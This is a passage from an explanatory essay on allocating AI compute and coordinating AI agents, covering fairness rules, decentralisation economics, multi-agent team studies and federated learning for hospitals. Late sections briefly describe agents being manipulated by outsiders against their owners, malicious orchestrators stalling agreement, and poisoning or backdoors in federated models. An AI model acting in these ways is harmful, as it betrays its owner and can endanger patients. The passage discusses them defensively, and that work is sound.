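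Dominant Resource Fairness starts from each user's dominant resource, the one of which they need the largest share. One of A's tasks takes 1/9 of the processors and 4/18 (or 2/9) of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. One of B's takes 3/9 (or 1/3) of the processors and only 1/18 of the memory, so B's is processors. The rule gives both users equal shares of their dominant resources. If A runs *x* tasks and B runs *y*:

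2x/9 = y/3, so y = 2x/3

The processors run out first, which gives:

x + 3y = 9, so x + 2x = 9, x = 3 and y = 2

A has 12 of the 18 GB and B has 6 of the 9 processors, so each holds two-thirds of the resource it needs most. In practice, the scheduler starts a task for the user whose dominant share is currently lowest whenever there is room, so it doesn't have to solve equations.

Under the assumptions of the original model, the rule has four useful properties:

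- With *n* users, each gets at least 1/*n* of their dominant resource, provided they have enough work to use it. Nobody does worse than with a private cluster of 1/*n* the size, and here both users finish a third more than under quotas.
- Nobody gains by lying. If B claims to need 2 GB per task, it still gets two tasks.
- Nobody would prefer another user's allocation. With B's 6 processors and 2 GB, A could run only half a task.
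- Nobody can run more tasks without someone else running fewer. Four gigabytes are idle, but there is no processor left to use them.

These properties are harder to get than they may seem, because rules that sound just as fair can lack them. In another of Ghodsi and colleagues' examples, equalising each user's total percentage across all resources leaves one of two users with 43 percent of both processors and memory. That user would be better off taking half the machines and leaving.

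The rule also has drawbacks. One is the idle memory, which trading would have put to use. *The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing* (2026) gives a case with three users in which more than a quarter of one resource goes unused. The protection against lying may also be weaker in practice than in theory. *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* (Metin, 2025) reports a strategy that lets users get more than a fair share by inflating their demands. The basic rule also takes no account of urgency, so an overnight research job counts as much as a biopsy that a surgeon is waiting for. The hospitals can give some users more weight, but they must first agree on the weights.

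### Why a fair rule still needs an allocator

Dominant Resource Fairness only works if somebody controls all the machines, measures what each user consumes and can refuse to start a task. Someone must also decide who counts as a user. If A registers twice under different names, the rule gives each of the three accounts an equal dominant share of 46 percent. A's two accounts together run 4.15 tasks instead of 3, while B falls from 2 to 1.38, less than it could run on half of the cluster.

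Forty hospitals with a joint cluster can manage this. They know one another, and they can appoint an operator and publish its logs so that any hospital can check whether the operator favours itself. Management would then be decentralised despite the central scheduler, because no single hospital could change the rule. The world market for compute has no such operator. Google and SpaceX own their chips and don't have to give anyone an equal share, so a hospital outside a pool has to buy compute at market prices or rely on subsidies or somebody's spare capacity.

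### Public programmes and peer-to-peer markets

Public compute programmes mainly address the lack of money. India's government said in 2025 that its IndiaAI Mission had made about 38,000 chips available to start-ups, researchers and others, at a subsidised average price of around 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. By October 2025 the EU had chosen 19 "AI factories", which are centres built around public supercomputers. The largest of these supercomputers, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. In the United States, the National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024, with companies contributing some of the compute. By 2025 the pilot had supported more than 400 research teams.

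Access to a few hundred chips would be a big improvement for a university group that could otherwise afford ten. But the programmes have little computing power compared with the leading companies. The first SpaceX data centre in Memphis, which Anthropic agreed to rent, has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, several times that of India's whole pool. The official figures cover machines and enrolments. To judge what the programmes have delivered, we would also need to know how many hours people used, how long they waited and how many applicants were turned away.

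These programmes also allocate compute centrally. Officials or expert panels decide which projects deserve it, and they may prefer well-known universities or fashionable topics. The advantage over a company is that a public body can be made to publish its criteria and hear appeals.

Peer-to-peer markets try to do without such a gatekeeper. Networks such as Akash, Aethir and Render let owners of spare chips rent them to strangers at prices set by competition. This could help customers whom the large clouds have refused, and it could bring idle machines into use. Delphi Digital says the networks draw on providers in 90 or more countries, but this describes only the sellers. The networks might still rent most of their machines to well-funded start-ups in California, so the figure is no evidence that they reach people who lacked compute before. Paid hours and the locations of buyers would be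 much better evidence.

Advertised prices can also mislead. If a chip costs $2 an hour but one job in five fails just before it finishes and has to start again, the real cost is $2.50 per useful hour. These markets are also best suited to small jobs that don't need fast connections between machines, and ordinary rents for such jobs have started to fall. A hospital might use one of these markets to test a model on public images, but it would need strong guarantees before sending patients' slides to a stranger's computer.

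## When do local decisions beat central ones?

The remaining complaint against central management is that it reduces participants' flexibility. A hospital that can afford all the compute it needs may still have to use model settings that somebody else chose for forty hospitals. Economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in governments and large companies. Their answers depend on how much participants' needs differ, how much participants harm one another by acting differently, and how much a central manager can learn about them.

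### Knowledge that is hard to send to a centre

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) replies to economists who thought that a planning board with enough data could run an economy. Hayek accepted that a board of experts might have the best scientific knowledge. But a lot of useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to leave half empty. Statistics can't convey this knowledge to a central board, because compiling them means grouping together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may matter for the decision.

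Suppose a vendor's records show that its model finds 94 percent of tumours on slides from one type of scanner. A technician at one hospital knows that the scanner there has blurred the edge of every image since somebody moved it last week, and that an engineer is coming on Thursday. Until then, the hospital should have a person check the edges. The engineer will have visited before the vendor notices the problem in its statistics.

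Hayek thought that economic problems arise only because things change. If nothing changed, a vendor serving forty hospitals could learn each one's needs once and then manage them all from its head office. The case for local decisions is therefore strongest where conditions change quickly.

However, people on the spot also need to know something about the rest of the world, and Hayek argued that they can learn it from prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and everyone who uses tin economises without having to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. Prices work the same way in parts of an AI ecosystem. If the rent for chips goes up, a hospital will postpone its research jobs. But a hospital can't learn from any price that its settings are causing trouble for the hospital next door, so local knowledge isn't enough for decisions like that.

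### The decentralisation theorem

In 1972 the economist Wallace Oates stated the case for local decisions as a theorem about public services. It applies to a service that affects only the people in the district where it is provided, and that costs the same whether a local or a central government provides it. If each local government chooses the best level of the service for its own residents, the result is at least as good as any single level that a central government could impose on every district. This is because each local government could also choose the central level, and would choose a different one only if it were better for its residents.

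The theorem can fail if one district's choice affects another, if central provision is cheaper, or if local governments don't serve their residents, for example by accepting too much pollution to attract employers.

Oates (2001), in *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*, applies the same thinking to three kinds of pollution. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so no district controls its own climate and a central standard is necessary. Drinking water quality is almost entirely a local matter, so each district can set its own standard. Most pollution falls between these cases because it harms the local area and also drifts into other districts. Some central intervention may then help, but Oates points out that a uniform standard is generally not best.

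Decisions about a shared AI model also differ in how far their effects spread. If one hospital's weak password could expose the records of all forty hospitals, a common security rule makes sense. The language in which the model writes its reports mainly affects the hospital using it, so that choice can be local. How readily the model flags a slide as suspicious falls in between, since patients and doctors move from one hospital to another.

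The theorem also assumes that a central government must treat every district alike. In *An Introduction to Decentralization Failure*, Breton objects that Oates makes this true by definition. Canada's federal government, for instance, pursues different fishing policies on its Atlantic and Pacific coasts. Where a central policy is uniform, that may be because people want it to be, as with the right to a passport. In *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024) accept that the assumption is not entirely realistic but consider it a useful approximation.

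The assumption that a centre must make the same decision for everyone is less accurate for software. A vendor can store a different setting for each of forty hospitals at almost no cost, although testing them all would cost more. If a centre can tailor its decisions, the case for local control has to rest on what the centre doesn't know.

### Two hospitals and one setting

A small model shows how these considerations fit together. Suppose that a vendor's diagnostic model has a setting from 0 to 10 for how readily it flags a slide. A clinic with one overworked pathologist would ideally set it at 2, and a large cancer centre would set it at 8. Each loses the square of the distance between its actual setting and its ideal. The pair also loses *k* times the square of the gap between their settings, because doctors who work at both places misread the results and patients who transfer need their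 slides read again. If the clinic's setting is *a* and the cancer centre's is *b*:

total loss = (a − 2)² + (b − 8)² + k(a − b)²

A uniform setting of 5 gives a loss of 3² + 3² = 18, whatever *k* is. If each hospital chooses its ideal setting, the only loss comes from the gap between the two settings, and equals 6² × *k* = 36*k*. Local choice is therefore better than uniformity when *k* is below 0.5.

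Both are poor solutions when *k* is exactly 0.5. Settings of 3.5 and 6.5 would cost 1.5² + 1.5² + 0.5 × 3² = 9, half as much as either. In general, the best compromise moves each hospital 6k/(1 + 2k) points towards the other, and costs 36k/(1 + 2k):

| k | Cost of free local choice | Cost of one setting of 5 | Best compromise | Cost of best compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 18 | 2.5 and 7.5 | 3 |
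| 0.5 | 18 | 18 | 3.5 and 6.5 | 9 |
| 2 | 72 | 18 | 4.4 and 5.6 | 14.4 |

As *k* rises, the compromise gets closer to 5 but never reaches it, so complete uniformity is never best in this model. It can be best if a second setting adds a fixed cost, such as a separate round of testing. When *k* is 2, the compromise saves only 3.6 compared with a single setting, so the single setting is better if the extra testing costs more than that.

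### Why participants exaggerate

To find the compromise, someone has to know that the ideals are 2 and 8. Suppose that *k* is 0.5, that the hospitals share the cost of the gap equally, and that the vendor asks each for its ideal and uses their answers to calculate the best pair of settings. If both answer honestly, each loses 4.5. But if the clinic says its ideal is 0.8, the vendor will choose 2.6 and 6.2. The clinic's loss then falls to 3.6, while the cancer centre's rises to about 6.5.

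The cancer centre can exaggerate too. If each hospital makes the best reply to the other's exaggeration, they will report 0.5 and 9.5, and the vendor will choose 2.75 and 7.25. The total loss is then 11.25, and each hospital loses about 5.6, more than if both had told the truth.

A sensible vendor would eventually stop taking these reports literally. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008) work out what happens then in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, using the same kind of losses. They model a company with two divisions, where each manager knows only their own division's needs. The managers either report to headquarters, which makes both decisions, or talk to each other and make one decision each. Nobody can check what a manager says or commit in advance to a response.

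Under these conditions, a manager can credibly report only a range, such as "somewhat low" or "very low", and not a precise value. The ranges are wider for needs further from the average, because managers with unusual needs have the most to gain from exaggerating. Headquarters therefore learns the least about divisions with unusual needs, which are also the ones a standard policy fits worst.

When coordination becomes more important, headquarters pays less attention to local needs, so managers exaggerate more and their reports become less informative. Communication between the managers becomes more informative, because if a mismatch would be expensive for both, each has more reason to take the other's plans into account and gains less from exaggerating. A greater need for coordination therefore does not necessarily strengthen the case for headquarters. Alonso and colleagues give the example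 of General Motors, where Alfred Sloan set up a technical committee in 1923 so that engineers from different divisions could exchange information, while the division managers kept their authority.

The table below applies the paper's formulas to managers who care only about their own divisions. The cost would be 100 if everyone knew everything and cooperated perfectly.

| k | Uncertainty left after reports to headquarters | Uncertainty left after managers talk to each other | Cost if headquarters decides | Cost if managers decide |
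|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3% | 23% | 116 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 22% | 116 | 118 |
| 2 | 10% | 18% | 115 | 125 |
| 10 | 13% | 15% | 114 | 120 |

Headquarters always knows more about the managers than they know about each other, but this information advantage shrinks as *k* grows. With managers this selfish, headquarters makes better decisions than they do once *k* is above about 0.4. Its lead narrows when *k* is very large, because everyone then chooses nearly the same setting whoever is in charge.

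The result changes if the managers also care about each other's divisions. Alonso and colleagues prove that if each manager gives no more than 17/28 of the weight (about 61 percent) to their own division, they do better without headquarters, however important coordination is. But the benefit can be tiny. With a 60–40 split and *k* at 2, the costs are 104.9 if the managers decide and 105.4 if headquarters does. A strong need for coordination is therefore not enough to justify central control, although it hardly matters who decides when participants are this cooperative. The choice matters much more when they are less so, as with hospitals that compete for the same patients.

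The argument also assumes that headquarters can't commit itself in advance. Alonso and colleagues note that in models where it can, a centralised organisation always does at least as well as a decentralised one. A vendor could commit itself by publishing a range of permitted settings. If it allows anything from 3.5 to 6.5, the clinic will choose 3.5 and the cancer centre 6.5. These settings are the best compromise, and neither hospital has to report anything. The vendor still needs a rough idea of how much hospitals differ, but it doesn't have to know which hospital needs what.

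### Common rules and retirement dates

Developers of general-purpose models face the same choice when they write rules for how a model behaves. A rule against discussing drug doses might protect a teenager but obstruct a pharmacist. Giving these two users different rules does little harm, so *k* is low and the developer can let each customer adapt the model. A rule against helping people build weapons is different, because the harm from relaxing it would fall mostly on outsiders rather than on the customer who relaxed it.

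A developer can fix a few rules for everybody and let its customers decide the rest. Breton describes a similar arrangement in Canadian healthcare, where the provinces run their own programmes but a national law sets minimum standards. Customers gain flexibility, but the developer still controls which rules are fixed.

Providers find it harder to be flexible about when a model disappears. Every old version they keep running takes up chips and staff time, so they have a reason to retire it for all customers on the same day. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared ways of organising teams of AI agents, and lost access to Claude Sonnet 3.7 partway through the work when Anthropic retired it in February 2026. A complete comparison of nine models, five types of organisation and six sets of tasks would have had 270 combinations. The study has 260,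 and the missing ten match the number that one model would have contributed on two sets of tasks. A newer model might well have performed better, but testing it would not have shown how Claude Sonnet 3.7 would have performed.

Losing ten results is not a disaster, but a hospital might have to pay to switch to the new model, and perhaps get new approval, by a date it did not choose. Customers who can switch quickly usually lose little, so the burden falls on those who need the most time. The provider can't easily identify them, because anyone who would like a few more months can claim to need the extra time.

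Charging for extra time would help to separate the two groups. If it costs a provider $100,000 a month to keep an old model running, and five hospitals would each pay $30,000 for another month, the extension is worthwhile. The hospitals' willingness to pay shows how badly they need the extension, much as it does for buyers of tin in Hayek's example. As with compute, this works less well for the poorest hospitals. An open-weight model avoids the problem for any hospital that can maintain its own copy.

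### Whether AI makes central control easier

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case for local decisions in two ways. It can turn local know-how into data that headquarters can copy, for instance by learning from recordings of skilled workers. It can also process far more information than any human manager, so headquarters can use what it collects.

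Their model includes a headquarters and *N* local managers, of whom headquarters has the capacity to coordinate only *K*. Coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort by some factor, while a manager working alone can realise a fraction α of the value that the same effort would have in partnership with headquarters. If the managers are alike, central ownership is certain to be better when

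factor > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With forty hospitals and α at 0.2, the factor has to exceed 4.8 if headquarters can coordinate only ten of them. If AI lets headquarters coordinate all forty, a factor above 1.21 is enough. The α term accounts for incentives, because managers who own their equipment have more reason to invest in local knowledge, and that incentive weakens when headquarters takes over.

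As early evidence, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe Mrs. Fields Cookies, an American chain whose headquarters used software in the 1980s to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. They also point out that single-shop businesses' share of American retail sales fell from about a half to a third between 1977 and 2007. But that decline came well before modern AI, and chains have other advantages, such as buying in bulk. The figures suggest at most that ordinary information technology favoured central control in retailing.

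Goldfarb argues in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that knowledge can also move from the centre to local decision-makers. In a restaurant franchise, headquarters often has the expertise that is hard to write down, such as how to market the food and manage suppliers, while the local owner follows a manual. An owner with a capable AI model could forecast demand and plan stock without headquarters, and might no longer need the franchise. Similarly, a small hospital that depends on a large one for advice might no longer need it.

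Goldfarb's argument depends on many people having access to powerful AI, and on competition preventing any developer from using its position to take control. The narrow gap between open-weight and closed models is encouraging. The economist Daron Acemoglu is more doubtful. In Khaleej Times' *Would AI-enabled communism work?*, he suggests that even an all-powerful language model might not capture the knowledge Hayek had in mind, but he also warns that the companies developing AI themselves centralise information, so a market with AI may not keep knowledge dispersed.

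Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that AI models can struggle with rare cases that have little data, and that a local decision-maker can react faster when messages take time to arrive. They expect most of these limits to matter less as AI improves.

AI will probably weaken the argument more for facts than for priorities. A model that reads a scanner's images directly could detect a blurred edge within minutes, without waiting for a technician to report it, which also leaves less room for exaggeration. But the clinic's preference for a setting of 2 depends partly on how its staff and patients weigh a missed tumour against an unnecessary biopsy. Hayek counted such priorities among the things that only the individuals concerned know. A vendor's AI can ask the clinic about them, but the clinic would have the same reason to exaggerate as before.

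## Do teams of AI agents need a central coordinator?

Teams of AI agents can often work without a central coordinator, and for many tasks a single agent does better than any team. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in steps, such as searching the web or running code, and uses each result to choose the next step. In a centrally managed team, one agent, called the orchestrator, assigns work to the others and checks or combines their results. Researchers can experiment on agents more easily than on the human managers in economists' models, because they can give the same AI models the same task and change only how they are organised.

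### Five designs on six kinds of task

The study in which Kim and colleagues lost access to Claude Sonnet 3.7 compared five designs:

- One agent does everything.
- Three independent agents each attempt the task, and the system joins their answers together without comparing them.
- An orchestrator divides the task among three agents and reviews their work, for up to five rounds.
- Three peers work on the task and discuss it for three rounds until they agree on an answer.
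- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its members can also exchange some messages directly.

The study first appeared in December 2025 and was revised in 2026. Its 260 combinations used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Every design had the same tools, instructions and total amount of reasoning, so a team couldn't score higher just by using more compute.

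The table shows how much better or worse each team did than one agent:

| Task | One agent's success rate | Independent agents | Orchestrator | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% | −6% |
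| Sequential planning | 56.8% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

These are relative changes, so the orchestrator's gain of 80.8 percent in financial analysis means the success rate rose from 34.9 to 63.1 percent. Peers gained almost as much, 74.5 percent. In web browsing, peers gained 9.2 percent and the orchestrator only 0.2 percent. Every team did worse than one agent at planning, with losses ranging from 39 percent for the hybrid to 70 percent for independent agents.

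The difference between finance and planning comes from how easily the work divides. When agents assess a merger, one can read the news, another can study the company's official filings, and a third can work out the effect on its operations. The planning tasks come from the game Minecraft, where an agent might have to make a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks into place and pressing a button. An orchestrator split this task among three agents, but only one had useful work to do. It had one of the other two research the recipe, which takes a single lookup, and the other check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

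Coordination also uses tokens that agents could spend on reasoning. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task. Independent agents took 58 percent more turns, peers 263 percent more, the orchestrated team 285 percent more and the hybrid 515 percent more. Every design averaged 4,800 tokens per task, so the single agent had about 670 tokens per turn and the hybrid had about 110. With three workers, using an orchestrator did not reduce communication, although in theory it can because workers talk only to the orchestrator instead of to each other.

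Teams tend to stop helping once a single agent working alone succeeds on about 45 percent of tasks. This is the statistically strongest finding, but it has exceptions, such as the peers' gain on office tasks. Part of the pattern may also be luck, because every team is compared with the same single-agent score. If that agent has a lucky run, all the teams look worse.

### What the error figures measure

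The study's most quoted result is that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 7.8 for peers, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for a team with an orchestrator. The 17.2 cannot mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as one agent. One agent failed on 53.4 percent of tasks on average, so even a team that failed every time would fail less than twice as often.

The figures are estimates of how much extra work arises when coordination goes wrong, based on the tokens in records of what the agents did. Kim and colleagues estimate that failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates imply a factor of 1.18 for independent agents and almost exactly 1 for the orchestrated team. Once they allowed for other features of the teams, the amplification figure had no clear effect on success.

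Checking one another's work seems to help. Agents working alone left out some necessary piece of earlier information in 16 to 25 percent of cases. A team of independent agents did so in 24.1 percent, but peer discussion cut this to 11.2 percent and an orchestrator to 8.3 percent, so peers provide most of the benefit without an orchestrator. The independent team was also unusually weak, since it didn't even take a vote. These results are good evidence that teams should compare their agents' answers, but weaker evidence that a central agent has to do it.

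### How far the results carry over

Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation to predict a team's performance. It explains about 37 percent of the variation in results it was not fitted to (R-squared = 0.373). Measuring coordination adds very little to this, since a simpler equation that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents has an R-squared of 0.360.

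The full equation identified the best design in 87 percent of held-out cases from the same benchmarks. It did worse on three newer models that Kim and colleagues tested on web browsing, predicting that the hybrid would be best for all three when it was best for none. Peers did best with Gemini 3.0 Pro and the orchestrator did best with Gemini 3.0 Flash, so the best design can differ even between models from the same company.

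The results for software and command-line work are less certain than the others because each combination was tested on only 20 tasks, which leaves a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The models in the main comparison date from 2025 and are much weaker than current ones. If the 45 percent threshold still holds, a single current agent should be enough for many of these tasks, although people will presumably give teams harder ones.

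### Agents that share files

Peers do much worse when they have to build something together. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of up to five agents a set of 20 linked programming jobs. They assigned the jobs in advance in one experiment, and in the other they let the agents choose jobs and discuss their choices by message.

Even a perfectly organised team can only save time on work that several agents can do at once. If *p* is the share of such work and *s* is the number of agents, Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, gives the largest possible speedup:

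speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Five agents can be at most 3.6 times as fast as one when they can share 90 percent of the work, and at most 1.2 times as fast when they can share only 20 percent.

The median team was 1.36 times as fast as one agent when jobs were assigned in advance, but 0.88 times as fast when the team organised itself. Self-organising teams also had a median of 19 failed software tests, compared with 4 for the other teams. Their members edited the same file at the same time, replaced one another's finished work, and started jobs that depended on code nobody had written yet. Adding members to these teams increased their token use but not their speed.

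Self-organisation had one advantage. When an agent was slow, the others could take over jobs it had not started. Teams typically waited 1.4 seconds per round for their slowest agent, compared with 2.6 seconds when assignments were fixed.

The peer agents in Kim and colleagues' study avoided most of these conflicts because they were discussing an answer, not editing the same code. The programming experiment may also exaggerate the value of an orchestrator. The researchers already knew which jobs depended on which and gave the first group a sound plan. An AI orchestrator would have had to work out the plan itself, and might have got it wrong. A rule that only one agent can edit a file at a time might have prevented many of the conflicts without putting any agent in charge.

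### Settings between the two extremes

If both extremes have drawbacks, a mixture might be better, as it was for the two hospitals that had to agree on a setting. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 settings, using the same five agents and model throughout. The settings range from an orchestrator that plans the whole task, picks workers and reviews their results, to a system where whichever agent has the task can do it, split it or pass it to another agent.

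At the 13 settings in between, a coordinating program cuts the task into pieces, sends each piece at random to either the orchestrated team or the peers, and combines the answers. The settings differ in the size of the pieces and in the chance that a piece goes to the peers.

| Test | Orchestrator only | Best intermediate setting | Peers only | Pieces sent to peers at the best intermediate setting |
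|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning puzzles | 21.7% | 88.7% | 95.3% | Almost all |
| Competition mathematics | 61.9% | 66.7% | 48.1% | 20% |
| General knowledge, after practice on puzzles | 66.2% | 85.6% | 84.1% | All |
| General knowledge, after practice on similar questions | 70.5% | 84.8% | 64.3% | Half or almost none (a tie) |
| Graduate-level questions | 55.8% | 73.0% | 55.4% | Almost none |
| Problems with two investors | 24.3% | 41.1% | 4.2% | Almost none |

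An intermediate setting came first in five of the six cases, but this would probably have happened even if the settings made no difference. Thirteen of the 15 settings were intermediate, so if scores differed only by luck, an intermediate setting would come first in 5.2 cases out of six on average.

Choosing the winner by its score also exaggerates how good it is, because the highest score usually belongs to a setting that got lucky. Each score is an average over two or three runs on 90 to 168 questions. If chance typically moves such an average by 2 percentage points, the best of 13 equally good settings will look about 3.3 points better than it is. The winner beat the orchestrator by 4.8 points in mathematics and the peers by 1.5 points in the first general-knowledge test, so luck could explain much of the first lead and all of the second. A fairer test would choose a setting on one group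 of questions and measure its accuracy on another.

At 14 to 17 points, the other three leads are unlikely to be due to luck, but they probably come from cutting the task into pieces, not from dividing control. In two of these cases, the best setting sent almost every piece to the orchestrated team, and in the third, a similar setting tied for first. On the reasoning puzzles, cutting the task into small pieces and leaving nearly all of them with the orchestrated team raised accuracy from 21.7 to 75 percent. Peng and colleagues warn that mixing the two methods may not have caused the gains. Every intermediate setting also relied on a central program to cut up the task and combine the answers.

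### When the orchestrator is the problem

An orchestrator can be a single point of failure even if its workers are excellent. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) explains that the workers generally can't see the whole task, so a bad division of the work affects everything they produce. Suppose a hospital's orchestrator doesn't pass on a patient's earlier biopsy. The final report is wrong even though one agent correctly describes the new slide and another correctly summarises the relevant research.

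*Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) examined failures in four kinds of work, including research and programming, and concluded that the orchestrator was the bottleneck. The tools were adequate, but the orchestrator typically lost track of the overall plan. In Kim and colleagues' tests of mixed teams on web browsing, however, a weak orchestrator with strong workers beat a strong orchestrator with weak workers for all three companies' models, by 42 to 37 percent with Anthropic's, for example. The gaps were only 2 to 5 points on 100 questions, so they may be due to chance, but they don't support spending most of the budget on the orchestrator.

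Better planning won't fix a malicious orchestrator. In some systems the agents take turns leading, and the others vote on whether to accept the leader's proposal. Jo (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, points out that several malicious leaders in a row can keep such a team from ever agreeing, and each failed round takes a long time because the models are slow. Jo's alternative has no leader. Several agents answer at once, others score the answers independently, and the system combines the scores in a way that limits the influence of dishonest scores. This should work as long as most of the scorers are honest, so someone still has to stop one participant from entering dozens of scorers under different names.

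### Agents with different owners

The agents in the experiments by Kim, Mieczkowski, Peng and their colleagues all worked for one owner and shared one goal, so the orchestrator had no reason to favour one worker over another, and the workers had no reason to mislead it. Forty hospitals that compete for patients would have conflicting goals. If a large hospital owned the orchestrator that assigned pathologists' spare hours, the others would have to trust that hospital not to put its own slides first.

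*Ripple Effect Protocol* (2025) argues that central orchestration works well within one organisation but doesn't extend to open networks of independently owned agents. Letting these agents exchange messages isn't enough either, because they can pass a task back and forth forever or fail to notice that it is finished. An agent that deals with outsiders must also stay loyal to its owner. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes how outsiders may use flattery, pressure or false urgency to get information or concessions the owner never approved. Models trained to help whoever is talking to them may be badly prepared for this.

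Markets are one way to coordinate agents whose owners want different things. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each gave an AI agent a $100 budget and a list of belongings to sell and things they might like to buy. The agents then bargained for a week without consulting their owners. No orchestrator matched buyers with sellers, but the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees exchanged the actual goods, though one received the same model of snowboard he already owned.

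In two parallel versions of the market, Anthropic secretly gave some people a weaker model. The stronger model earned $2.68 more when it sold an item and paid $2.45 less when it bought one, at a median price of $12. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker one, to the same buyer. Yet people with the weaker model rated their deals as equally fair. A small clinic with a cheap agent could lose out to a teaching hospital for years without realising it.

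A market without an orchestrator can still have a powerful centre. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents looked for restaurants and building contractors, and businesses' agents made them offers. One central platform handled the searches, messages and payments. The best models came close to the ideal outcome when the search was perfect, but results got much worse as the market grew. Every model tended to accept the first offer it received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable as a good offer. Whoever runs such a platform can therefore decide which businesses succeed by choosing whose offers arrive first. Anthropic's market gave agents their turns at random, so none could win by responding faster.

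These are mild tests of conflicting interests, because Anthropic's traders were colleagues who had volunteered and the businesses in the simulation were invented. Neither experiment ran the same trades with an orchestrator, so they can't show whether rival organisations would do better with one. An orchestrator that knew what everybody was willing to pay could find good trades that bargaining misses, but sellers, like the two hospitals, would have a reason to exaggerate.

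## Can AI be trained and run without a central operator?

Organisations that don't fully trust one another can train a model together without pooling their data or sharing a data centre. But the large projects so far have all relied on a central operator for some of the work, even when they ran on strangers' machines.

### Federated averaging

The standard way to train one model on data scattered across sites such as hospitals is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2017. A server holds the current model, which is essentially a long list of numbers called parameters, and sends a copy to each hospital. Each hospital trains its copy on its own records for a while, then sends back the change in each parameter, together called an update, and the number of records it used. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to hospitals with more records, adds the result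 to the model and repeats the process.

Suppose that three hospitals have 100, 300 and 600 records, and that their updates to one parameter are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. The average is:

(100 × 0.2 + 300 × 0.4 + 600 × 0.1) / 1,000 = 0.2

The server raises that parameter by 0.2 and repeats the calculation for all the others. Keeping the records in the hospitals doesn't guarantee privacy. Singh and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes reconstruct training data from a model, and that encrypted computation on data from many owners is still impractical.

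If the smallest hospital reports 10 instead of 0.2, the average becomes 1.18, nearly six times what it should be, even though this hospital has only a tenth of the records. The wrong number could come from a software bug or from someone trying to damage the model, an attack researchers call poisoning.

The usual defence is robust aggregation, which replaces the average with a rule that limits how far extreme values can move the result. The median of 10, 0.4 and 0.1 is 0.4. This is still twice the honest average, but the median will stay between 0.1 and 0.4 whatever the smallest hospital reports. Another rule cuts any unusually large update down to the median size before averaging. The 10 then counts as 0.4, and the weighted average is 0.22.

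Both rules can also suppress updates from honest hospitals. If six of forty hospitals have an older scanner, their updates may look extreme because their slides are different, and a median will mostly follow the other thirty-four. The rules are weak against an attacker who sends updates of normal size. Singh and colleagues mention backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model. For example, a diagnostic model could work well on ordinary slides but miss tumours on slides with a particular mark.

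### Removing the server

The averaging server is itself a central component. If it fails, training stops. Whoever runs it can also leave out a hospital's updates or alter the model. In peer-to-peer averaging, participants average their numbers directly with one another, without a server.

The three hospitals, A, B and C, have updates of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. First A and B average theirs, so both have 0.3. Then B and C average to 0.2, C and A to 0.25, and A and B again to 0.225. After these four exchanges the hospitals have 0.225, 0.225 and 0.25, close to the plain average of 0.233. To give larger hospitals more weight, they can instead average two numbers separately, each hospital's number of records and that number multiplied by its update. Dividing the second average by the first gives 0.2, the same result as the server's.

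Poisoning is harder to stop without a server, because nobody sees all the updates at once. If hospital A starts with 10, plain peer-to-peer averaging moves all three hospitals' values towards 3.5. A hospital can compare the numbers its neighbours send, but with only two or three neighbours it can't easily tell which number is wrong.

Software exists for federated learning both with and without a central server. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) calls Flower perhaps the largest open-source effort in this field, and lists other projects that work without a central server. Even without one, somebody still has to choose the model, decide how the training data is labelled (what counts as a tumour, for example) and decide who may take part.

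### Federations of hospitals and drug companies

Medical federations have produced good results with central leadership. In 2021, Dayan and colleagues described a project, led by Nvidia and the American hospital group Mass General Brigham, in which 20 institutions around the world trained a model to predict how much oxygen patients with COVID-19 symptoms will need. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. The shared model averaged more than 0.92, 16 percent better than models that each institution trained on its own data.

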